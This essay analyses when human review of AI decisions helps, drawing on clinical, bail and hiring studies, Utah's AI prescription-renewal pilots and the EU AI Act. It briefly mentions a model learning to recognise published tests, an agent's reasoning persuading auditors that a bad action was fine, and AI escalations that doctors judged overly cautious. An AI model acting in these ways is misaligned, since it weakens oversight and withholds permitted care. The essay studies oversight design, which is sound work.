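The AI alone was right about 91 percent of the time. The clinicians were right 87.2 percent of the time alone and 96.4 percent of the time with the AI, so together they were more accurate than either was alone. Even the 15 clinicians with no sports-medicine training, who were right only 79 percent of the time alone, outperformed the AI when they used it, reaching 95.5 percent.

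This result is contrary to the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, and several features of the experiment may explain why. The clinicians saw the patient's medical history, while the AI worked from the scan. The screen showed how reliable the AI had been at each level of confidence. The researchers had also shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them to be wary when its confidence was low.

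The clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 readings with the AI, compared with roughly 1,020 without it. The researchers attributed 132 of the 290 errors (45.5 percent) to automation bias. In those readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI went wrong when the AI was wrong. In 833 other readings, a clinician who had been wrong without the AI got the answer right when the AI was right.

Even the 132 may overstate the bias, because people who read the same scan twice don't always give the same answer. When the AI was wrong, clinicians also switched from a wrong answer to the right one about 60 times, which the AI's mistake can hardly have caused. Still, the bias was real enough to worry about, and the clinicians couldn't see it. All 20 whom researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

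The harm was concentrated in scans about which the AI was unsure. The researchers estimated that hiding its diagnosis for the 16 riskiest scans would have avoided 55 of the 132 misled readings, lost 27 of the 833 corrections, and reduced total errors from 290 to 265. However, this approach may stop helping as AI improves. In the simulations in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, withholding weak predictions helped when the human performed better than the AI, but showing every prediction worked better when the AI was the stronger performer.

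| Test | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, written cases | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |
| Beijing, knee scans | 87.2% | 91% | 96.4% |
| Ferber and colleagues, emergency cases | 71.1–78.1% | 87.8% | – |
| MAI-DxO, difficult published cases | 22–36% | 83% | – |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | – |

### Which side of break-even

The break-even condition for review also shows how selective a reviewer has to be. With an AI error rate *e*, a detection rate *d* and a false override rate *f*, review reduces errors when:

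*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The left-hand side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to fix a wrong output than to spoil a right one. If the AI errs in 30 percent of cases, this ratio has to exceed 2.3 for review to reduce errors. At an error rate of 9 percent it has to exceed 10, and at 1 percent it has to exceed 99. Reviewers therefore have to become more discriminating as the AI improves, or they will introduce more errors than they fix.

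In the knee-scan results, the AI was wrong in 9.1 percent of readings, and clinicians gave the right answer in 67 percent of those. When the AI was right, clinicians gave a wrong answer 0.7 percent of the time. The 67 percent is about 100 times the 0.7 percent. It only had to be more than about ten times as high for review to reduce errors, because the AI was right about ten times as often as it was wrong.

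A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez discusses, had a very different result. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

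| Reviewers | AI error rate | Errors fixed (*d*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | *d*/*f* needed | *d*/*f* achieved | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, all clinicians | 9.1% | 67% | 0.7% | 10 | about 100 | 3.6% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 30% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 28.7% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 30% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 35.7% |
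| Mammograms, inexperienced | 30% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 38.3% |

The inexperienced radiologists were no more likely to fix a wrong suggestion than to spoil a right one. Since 70 percent of the suggestions were right, their changes made the results much worse. The very experienced group improved the results, but by too little to mean much. If the suggestions had been wrong 10 percent of the time instead of 30, all three groups would have made the results worse.

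These figures shouldn't be used directly in a hospital's plans, because both experiments tested advice and each involved few distinct AI errors, about 18 scans in Beijing and 12 mammograms in the other. Radiologists also rated the mammograms on a scale with several categories, so a wrong rating wasn't necessarily a missed cancer. The comparison does show that trained clinicians can end up well above or well below break-even.

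Other results allow only part of the calculation. In detecting fake hotel reviews, adding people raised the error rate from 27 percent for the AI alone to 31 percent for the pair, but the totals don't separate the errors people fixed from the correct answers they spoiled. MAI-DxO has an error rate of 17 percent, so a reviewer would need a ratio of about 4.9. Nobody knows whether physicians who solve a third of those cases on their own would achieve it.

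Explaining an AI's outputs to reviewers may do little to help them catch its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 572 clinicians and nine cases of hospitalized patients. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in the very old. The clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent at baseline and fell by about 11 points with a biased model. Image-based explanations of the model's output recovered little of this loss, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

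### A trial of 100,000 women

Readers in laboratory studies know that they're in an experiment and that no patient will suffer if they're careless. The Swedish MASAI trial avoids this problem. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending routine breast screening to one of two groups. In the standard care group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most of these mammograms then went to one radiologist, and only the highest-risk ones went to two.

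Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI arm found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard care, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial's main results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, included the rate of cancers found between screening rounds, some of which the screening had missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 under standard care. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI arm was no worse, which was all the trial was designed to test.

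The trial is strong evidence for removing some human reading, but not for removing all of it, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and radiologists decided whom to call back. The trial also didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show what the remaining radiologist contributed. That radiologist may have been essential, or may have dismissed some cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

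### Judges, lenders and hiring managers

Outside medicine, the closest thing to review is an official starting from an algorithm's recommendation, with the power to depart from it. Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran two influential experiments on this in 2019. In *Disparate Interactions*, more than 500 online workers estimated how likely real American defendants were to reoffend or miss court if released before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse predictions than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were.

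The score pushed participants' estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this disparity, because it came from how people used the score.

Green and Chen's second experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the algorithm's score. Some of these improved people's predictions, but under all of them participants showed bias and did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed well. Participants predicted less accurately than the algorithm, but the experiment doesn't establish a break-even point, because the participants were laypeople with little at stake and gave probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting an output.

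Judges are a better test of review but harder to study, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Courts often assign bail cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more people than others, so the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges are evidence about the kind of defendant stricter judges detain.

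Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The average result across all judges would support ending overrides, but doing so would also end the ones that worked. The study measured performance by misconduct before trial, so a judge who released a risky defendant because a child had nobody else at home would count as having made an error, even if the law allowed that reason.

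Overrides can add to racial disparity even where they're meant to correct it. Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants an algorithm rated low or moderate risk. Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that within the moderate-risk group, judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

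Evidence from hiring supports the same conclusion. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored job test for low-skilled service work. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers could still choose a candidate with a lower score, but the more often a manager did so, the sooner that manager's hires tended to leave. If managers had mostly been using good private information, such as an impressive interview, their hires should have stayed longer instead. The study measured how long people stayed, and managers may have gained something else in exchange, perhaps quicker or more pleasant workers.

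Effort is part of the explanation. *Check the box!*, which examines AI that shortlists job applicants, found that how intensively people verified its output affected the quality of their decisions. But checking harder helps only with errors that a check can reveal. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, also on hiring, quotes a definition of automation bias that distinguishes overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it from following the system when its advice is wrong. A manager who reads the AI's shortlist carefully may avoid the second mistake and still never look at the good candidates it left out.

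### When people know something the AI doesn't

The reviewers who helped usually had information the AI lacked. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the successful judges made more use of relevant private information and that the unsuccessful ones overreacted to striking events. The clinicians in Beijing had the patient's history. Without extra information, a reviewer can help only by interpreting the same evidence better. That becomes unlikely once the AI is clearly more accurate, though MIRA's 18 rescuable errors show that it's still possible.

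Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score the risk to a child when someone calls its hotline about suspected maltreatment. For a time, a glitch caused the system to show wrong scores in some cases. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared these with the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The hotline's staff didn't know about the glitch, but they were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

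These staff had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so a score that made no sense stood out. This suggests that reviewers can catch errors caused by bad data or broken software, but it gives less reason to expect them to catch a mistaken rule that they themselves accept, such as Michigan's wage averaging.

Extra information can also lead a reviewer to make worse decisions. Suppose a judge has noticed that a defendant was rude in court. If rudeness is unrelated to the risk of absconding, acting on it makes the judge's decisions worse, even though the judge feels well informed. To test whether review helps, one can look only at the cases in which the reviewer changed the outcome. If each output is either right or wrong, and changing a wrong output always corrects it, review reduces errors only when more than half of the changes were improvements. A reviewer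 who overrides a very accurate AI on a hunch alone will rarely meet that standard.

Human reviewers can also lose the advantage of having evidence the AI lacks. MIRA takes a medical history and orders its own tests, so it has evidence that earlier systems had to get from a doctor. A reviewer who helped mainly by asking the patient another question loses that advantage when the AI can ask it. Reviewers will probably keep their advantage longer when the evidence comes from a physical examination, a phone call to a reluctant witness or knowledge of how a local office works in practice.

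### Where a less accurate reviewer is worth having

The case for review by a person less accurate than the AI is strongest when the reviewer can see evidence that the AI can't, the AI's mistakes look odd given that evidence, and the reviewer rarely intervenes. The hotline staff and the knee-scan clinicians were in roughly that position. An employer shouldn't reject such a reviewer based on a test of their accuracy without the AI.

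When reviewers have the same evidence as a more accurate AI, we should expect by default that they will increase the number of errors if they override it freely. The pooled results up to 2023 and the results for the inexperienced radiologists and most of the bail judges support this. The total harm from errors won't necessarily increase.

It is hardest to judge whether human review helps when the AI acts by default, errs in perhaps 1 case in 1,000, and can be overridden by a person. This case is also becoming the most common. To help, the person would have to be about 1,000 times more likely to fix a wrong output than to spoil a right one. None of the experiments above comes close to these conditions. They mostly tested advice, at AI error rates of 9 percent or more, over a few dozen or a few hundred cases. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 cases would contain about 10 AI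 errors and 9,990 correct answers that the reviewer could spoil. The knee-scan clinicians, who did better than any other reviewers with a measurable ratio, would have fixed about 7 of those errors and spoiled about 66 correct answers.

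## What evidence would justify ending human review

An organisation that wants to stop checking its AI's decisions must decide how much evidence is enough. Utah's agreements with companies whose AI systems renew prescriptions set how many cases doctors must review before scaling back their checks and, in one pilot, how often the doctors must agree with the AI.

### Utah's three phases

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the oldest of these pilots. A patient pays $4, proves their identity, photographs the label of their current medicine and answers the AI's questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The AI then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances, and the AI can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

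Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), human review shrinks in three phases:

- *Phase one*: for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- *Phase two*: for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
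- *Phase three*: doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The agreement lists things to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but gives no figure that any of them must reach.

Accounts of the pilot differ on how its threshold of 250 is measured. In the agreement, it is 250 patients, whatever drug they take. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the requirement for advancing to phase two changed from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medications. The state must still approve the move.

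250 prescriptions average little more than one for each of the 190 drugs, so the original rule could have ended advance review for a drug before any doctor had seen the AI renew it. Counting by group is safer but slower. The original agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, and if those are the groups, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list could leave phase one.

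Legion Health's pilot covers a narrower set of psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, and does have pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors check the first 250 requests before the prescriptions are sent out and must agree with the AI in more than 98 percent of them. They check the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree in more than 99 percent. Monthly random sampling follows. At every stage, the AI must hand the case to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

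### What the first nine months produced

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Doctors agreed with 69 percent of the AI's escalations on clinical grounds and called the rest "overly cautious".

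Later figures come from records the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, two doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Doctronic has said publicly that there were no adverse events, which could be true despite these concerns because a doctor who objects in phase one can stop the renewal.

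ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July the pilot was still in phase one and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so at most two medication groups could have reached 250 renewals.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. A patient who keeps refilling without this assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

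The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before dispatch, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The letter adds that the state can change or cancel the pilot if the AI misses its safety benchmarks. In a separate statement, quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the department called the board's concerns "rooted in misperceptions" and said the law hadn't required it to consult the board.

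The state's reply defends phase one well but is a weaker answer to the board's clinical argument, which applies mainly to the later phases, when patients will get renewals that no doctor has assessed. The two sides could agree that the pilot was safe in April and still disagree about what would make it safe to withdraw the doctor. They have begun to discuss this in regular meetings between a working group from the board and the state's AI office.

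In October the state added three pilots and announced partnerships with third-party evaluators. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise programmes, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne creams to new patients. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually run without human review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages for Nolla. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, doctors review prescriptions daily after the AI issues them. After that, they check a weekly sample. Nolla's AI has the harder job because it chooses a treatment instead of continuing one, yet it has the shortest period of full review, presumably because acne creams are low-risk.

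The state says evaluators it approves will vet new proposals. That should improve the plans, but outsiders also need to judge the results before anyone decides to end human review.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose doctors review *n* renewals and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to ask how high *p* could be before that chance falls below 5 percent, which gives:

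*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Finding no errors in 250 cases is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.2 percent. At that rate, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would get about 1,200 wrong. The table also shows the weakest results that would still meet Legion's thresholds, counting each disagreement as an error.

| Cases reviewed | Errors found | True rate could be as high as |
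|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 0 | 1.2% |
| 250 | 4 (the most that "above 98%" allows) | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 9 (the most that "above 99%" allows) | 1.6% |

A system can also pass by luck. If doctors would disagree with an AI 3 percent of the time in the long run, it has about a 13 percent chance of passing Legion's first stage. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, but by then it would have sent out about 30 renewals that a doctor would have stopped. Doctronic's 13 safety disagreements suggest a similar rate. If they came from its completed renewals, of which there were fewer than 600, the rate was above 2 percent, which is too high to pass Legion's first stage.

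The second stage is only this informative if doctors review every case. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors check 10 percent of cases in Doctronic's phase two, but the agreement requires them to check all cases. Checking 10 percent of 1,000 renewals would give 100 reviews, and even if those found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent.

The acceptable error rate depends on the break-even point, which is lower for drugs where a missed error does more harm. Doctronic's list includes both apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding, and loratadine, a hay fever tablet, so it makes little sense to use one pass mark for both. A few hundred cases provide almost no evidence about harms as rare as 1 in 10,000, and audits for rare misconduct have the same limitation.

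### Agreement is not correctness

Legion's pass marks, and most of Doctronic's published results, measure how often a doctor agrees with the AI. A doctor and an AI can agree and both be wrong, especially if they work from the same incomplete information. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found no evidence in the public materials that the system can see laboratory results. The article states, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a patient's last test was abnormal and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI may approve the renewal, the reviewer may agree, and the case will count as a success.

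High agreement is also easy when nearly every request is fine. If 1 request in 200 should be refused, a program that approved everything would agree with a perfect doctor 99.5 percent of the time. It would probably pass both of Legion's marks while approving every dangerous renewal. Doctronic's AI is clearly more careful, since it declined to recommend renewal in 28 percent of cases. But an overall agreement rate can't distinguish a careful system from a careless one, so the state should separately measure performance on requests that the AI ought to refuse. Seeded faults, such as an invented patient who mentions a new drug that interacts with the old one, would help here too.

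Another problem with the 97 percent figure is that a second doctor reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could remove objections but not add them. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor questioned about 9, and the second cleared about 6 of those. We don't know whether a second doctor would have questioned any of the other 91. The company's data sheet attributes the pattern to ordinary disagreement between doctors, which surely explains some of it. But if the first doctor's objections had been purely random, the second would be expected to uphold only about 9 percent of them, rather than the roughly one third that were upheld.

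Low agreement can also mislead, by making the AI look worse than it is. Doctors differ among themselves, and they don't always examine renewals closely. Doctronic's proposal notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly weighs the benefits of giving the AI access to health records against the information that people who renew prescriptions normally have. If reviewers would also question 9 percent of ordinary doctors' renewals, the AI is doing no worse than current practice on this measure. The state could find out by mixing a few hundred doctors' renewals into the reviewers' pile without telling them which are which.

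The best test of correctness would have clinicians decide each case from the patient's full record before they see the AI's answer. It would also follow patients for some months, because a bad renewal may not cause problems until the pills have run out.

### Who employs the reviewers

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews that produced the 91 and 97 percent figures. They may have been fair, but their employer benefits when the pilot advances. Reviewers can easily be generous when a renewal is borderline, and those who work with a system every day may start to decide cases the way it does.

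In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported that no independent evaluation was planned. The state has since begun one, using ten volunteer clinicians. This is a considerable improvement, but if each of 600 renewals were read twice, each volunteer would have 120 cases to read unpaid. A company that wants to end review could reasonably pay for the evaluation, as long as the state chooses the clinicians, draws the cases at random and publishes the result whether or not it favours the company.

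Independent judges are also useful for deciding what counts as an error. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that its doctors thought the AI had escalated needlessly. If the same doctors judge the new approvals, the company will be using their opinions both to adjust the AI and to show that the adjustment was safe.

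### When to restart the count

An error-free record is evidence only about the software and the kinds of patients it covers. Suppose doctors find no errors in 1,000 renewals, of which 900 were for blood pressure and 100 for depression. The overall error rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but the rate for depression could still be as high as 3 percent. Utah's switch to counting by medication group addresses this problem but doesn't account for differences between patients. Doctors who review 250 blood-pressure renewals for people in their forties learn little about the error rate for people in their eighties with failing kidneys.

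Software updates raise the same difficulty. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and says that clinical outcomes will feed back into the AI's training, but it counts patients toward each phase regardless of which version handled them. A new version tuned to escalate less would approve the kind of case that the old version left to doctors, so the old version's record would be a poor guide to how the new one would handle them.

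Companies could fairly object that if every small update restarted a count of 1,250, review would never end. A practical compromise is to run each new version on stored cases with known answers, including many that it should refuse. The live count would restart if the underlying model changed, if the company added drugs or types of patient, or if decisions on the stored cases shifted by more than an agreed amount. These restarts would also slow "scope creep", where approval of one use quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone had planned. The law professor Michelle Mello warns of this in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

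### Safety drivers and eye screening

Companies that develop driverless cars have removed human drivers in similar stages. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the service to the public. Safety is harder to demonstrate statistically than in Utah because fatal crashes are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation follows the same 3/*n* rule. No company could wait that long, so companies count more common events, such as minor crashes, and keep counting after they remove the driver.

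California has also had to make one company put drivers back in its cars. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver but let it continue testing with one. The regulator said Cruise had at first shown it video that stopped before the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time, but the episode shows why it is risky to rely on a company for evidence about its own system.

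Eye screening relied on one large trial instead of a gradual withdrawal of human review. IDx-DR is software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. Before American regulators authorised it in 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. They set the pass marks in advance, at 85 percent for detecting disease and 82.5 percent for correctly clearing people without it. The software scored 87.2 and 90.7 percent.

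A program that cleared everyone would have failed this test. An independent reading centre supplied the correct answers, using more detailed images than the software had, so the software couldn't pass by making the same mistake as a doctor. Patients in whom the software finds disease still go on to an eye specialist for human judgement. The equivalent in Utah would be to test the AI against full medical records before launch, with separate pass marks for safe and dangerous renewals. Such a trial can still miss problems that appear only in everyday use, which Utah's phases are better able to catch.

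### What a pass mark leaves open

All these thresholds concern mistakes. If an AI met them all, humans would no longer need to review its work to catch errors, but the other four reasons for review would remain largely unchanged.

An agreement rate from ordinary requests is little evidence of whether the system is misaligned or how it behaves under pressure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months into the pilot, mentions an outside team that attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities. Routine renewals might never have exposed them. Misaligned aims probably pose little risk here, mainly because the AI is allowed to take only a few actions.

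Accountability depends on legal terms that a better score doesn't change. The state says that every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, but in the original agreement it promised not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article adds that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration.

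The medical board's complaint that nobody consulted it concerns authority, so 99 percent agreement wouldn't resolve it. Utah's legislature did create the AI office, which must report to it every year, and each pilot has a limited term that the office can extend. Elected politicians therefore get a regular chance to object, but they don't periodically vote on reauthorisation. Utah's pass marks also don't test whether doctors who stop handling renewals keep the skill to spot a drug interaction unaided. These doctors may also see their patients less. Stanford Law School notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for check-ups, a benefit that doesn't depend on whether the renewal was correct.

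### The parts of a sunset clause

A full sunset clause for error-catching review has five parts. Most organisations lack at least one of them. Utah's pilots have some version of all five, but the last two are underdeveloped.

| Part | Utah's pilots | A fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Mainly agreement with the reviewing doctor | Serious errors, with separate pass marks for requests the AI should approve and should refuse |
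| Sample | 250 and then 1,000 for Doctronic and Legion | Enough cases in each drug and patient group to rule out an unacceptable rate, with a restart after major changes |
| Judge | Company doctors; the state approves the advance | Clinicians chosen by the state, who have the full record and decide before seeing the AI's answer |
| Residual audit | 5–10% of Doctronic's renewals each month | A fixed number of cases from each group each month, plus follow-up of patients |
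| Trigger for restoring review | The state may change or end the pilot at any time | A stated result that restores review automatically |

A percentage is a poor basis for the audit because it gives tiny samples when few people use the service. Doctronic's AI averaged fewer than 67 renewals a month from January to September, so at that rate a 5 to 10 percent audit would cover three to seven a month. If 5 percent of renewals were wrong, a sample of seven would include at least one wrong renewal only about 30 percent of the time.

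Organisations are most likely to leave out the trigger. Utah's AI office says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance" of a pilot, but this doesn't move the pilot back to an earlier stage. The state's general power to end a pilot is valuable, but without a number agreed in advance, officials have to decide when to use it, probably while the company is arguing that the latest error was a fluke.

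Suppose the state accepts an error rate of 0.3 percent in one group of drugs, audits 100 random renewals a month and restores full review whenever it finds two or more serious errors. If the rate stays at 0.3 percent, the state will restore review by chance in about 4 percent of months, or roughly once every two years. If an update raises the rate to 3 percent, the state will restore review within one month about 80 percent of the time and within two months about 96 percent of the time. The clause should also require the state to restore review immediately after a death or serious injury that the AI may have caused, and to keep it in place until investigators find the cause.

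The company then needs enough doctors to do the reviewing. If it handles 5,000 renewals a month and each takes a doctor five minutes to review, full review takes more than 400 hours of doctors' time a month. A company that let its reviewers go when phase three began couldn't supply those hours within a week, so the clause should require it either to keep enough doctors on call or to stop issuing renewals until it has them.

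## Whether one arrangement can serve several reasons

An organisation that already pays people to check its AI will want them to serve the other reasons for oversight too. The table shows what each reason requires.

| Reason | Staffing | Information access | Sunset condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Subject experts with time for each case | The case file first, then the AI's output and its evidence | The AI's error rate stays below the reviewers' break-even point for that type of case |
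| Detecting misalignment | A small independent team that can halt deployment | Logs, training records, the model's reasoning, incident reports from every user | A validated method rules out dangerous aims, or the system is too limited to do much harm |
| Accountability | A named person with authority to refuse | The output, the evidence and a record of who decided what | The law makes someone else answer for the decision and explain it |
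| Democratic legitimacy | An elected body, a lay panel and an independent appeal | Rules, error rates by group, appeal results, the supplier's contract | The public can vote to end approval of single cases, but keeps the power to revoke |
| Preserving skill | Everyone who might take over, and trainees | The case without the AI's answer, then the answer as feedback | Nobody needs the skill as a fallback, to judge the AI or to train successors |

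Some of these reasons are easy to serve together. A caseworker who works out a claim before seeing the AI's answer both catches errors and stays in practice. In other cases, serving one reason well makes it harder to serve another.

### Conflicts between the designs

Reviewers should decide before they see the AI's output, but anyone who has to explain a decision or find out why a system behaved strangely needs to know what the system did. An organisation can usually meet both needs by having the reviewer record a judgement, open the AI's output, and then record a final decision, with all three kept in a log. This gives up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. If a claim takes 20 minutes to work out and 5 minutes to check against a finished answer, a reviewer who decides first gets through a quarter as many claims. An office might therefore require this order only for serious decisions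 and a random tenth of the rest.

Withholding the AI's answer until reviewers have reached their own doesn't work for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because there is no single answer to withhold. Auditors have to read what the agent did, and its written reasoning may persuade them that a bad action was fine. One auditor could read only the actions while another also reads the reasoning.

Auditing a decision independently and being accountable for it require at least two people, whatever order the steps come in. Someone who will answer for a decision has a motive to defend it, which makes them a poor auditor of it, and an independent auditor can't fairly be blamed for a decision they didn't make. In a small firm, two colleagues could review each other's decisions, but they probably share a manager who would rather not hear that the software is faulty.

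Experts and lay people are good at answering different questions. A lay panel can decide how many innocent people an office may accuse to catch one more cheat, but it probably won't notice that the software averages wages over the wrong period. But experts usually write the list of options the panel chooses from. If an agency's statisticians offer a strict setting and a lenient one, the panel may never learn that phoning claimants first would spare many innocent people from being accused under either setting. Even with its own adviser, the panel needs the right to ask for an option that isn't on the list.

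Some tests work only if they stay secret. Reviewers who know which cases contain planted errors will catch them all, and a model may learn to recognise a published test. But the public can't judge a system without seeing its results. An agency can publish the method and scores immediately, then release the test cases once it has replaced them. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tests in advance, which would let anyone confirm later that the tests hadn't changed. Until the release, citizens have to trust the testers, so it matters who appoints them.

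The last conflict is between selective review and having a named person for every case. Checking only the hard cases is often the best way to reduce errors, but people whose cases nobody checked may still want someone to answer for the result. A senior official can answer for all the unchecked cases as a group, provided those cases all follow one rule. This works for late-filing penalties, but an accusation of fraud depends on what one person intended, so a named caseworker should decide it. Selective review also takes the easy cases away from trainees, who then need another way to practice.

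### The EU's AI Act

Lawmakers have had to choose among these designs, though they seldom present it as a choice. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act split responsibility for oversight between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

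Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This aim fits catching errors better than it fits accountability, because the overseer needn't be the person who answers for the decision. The two articles don't require anyone to practise without the AI, although an overseer who could no longer judge a case would hardly count as competent.

In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who the human in the loop is. That's fair for most systems, but the Act is more specific about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

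The overseers mostly have information about single outputs and the system's known limits. Organisations must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which helps people reconstruct decisions. The overseers have no general right to see training records, which makes it hard for them to look for misalignment.

Bauer points out that the Act requires the person to really be able to override the system, but a regulator can easily observe only procedure, such as whether a company assigned and trained somebody. This is a serious weakness, but seeded faults would reduce it, because a regulator could ask how many of them the overseers caught and how often they overturned correct outputs.

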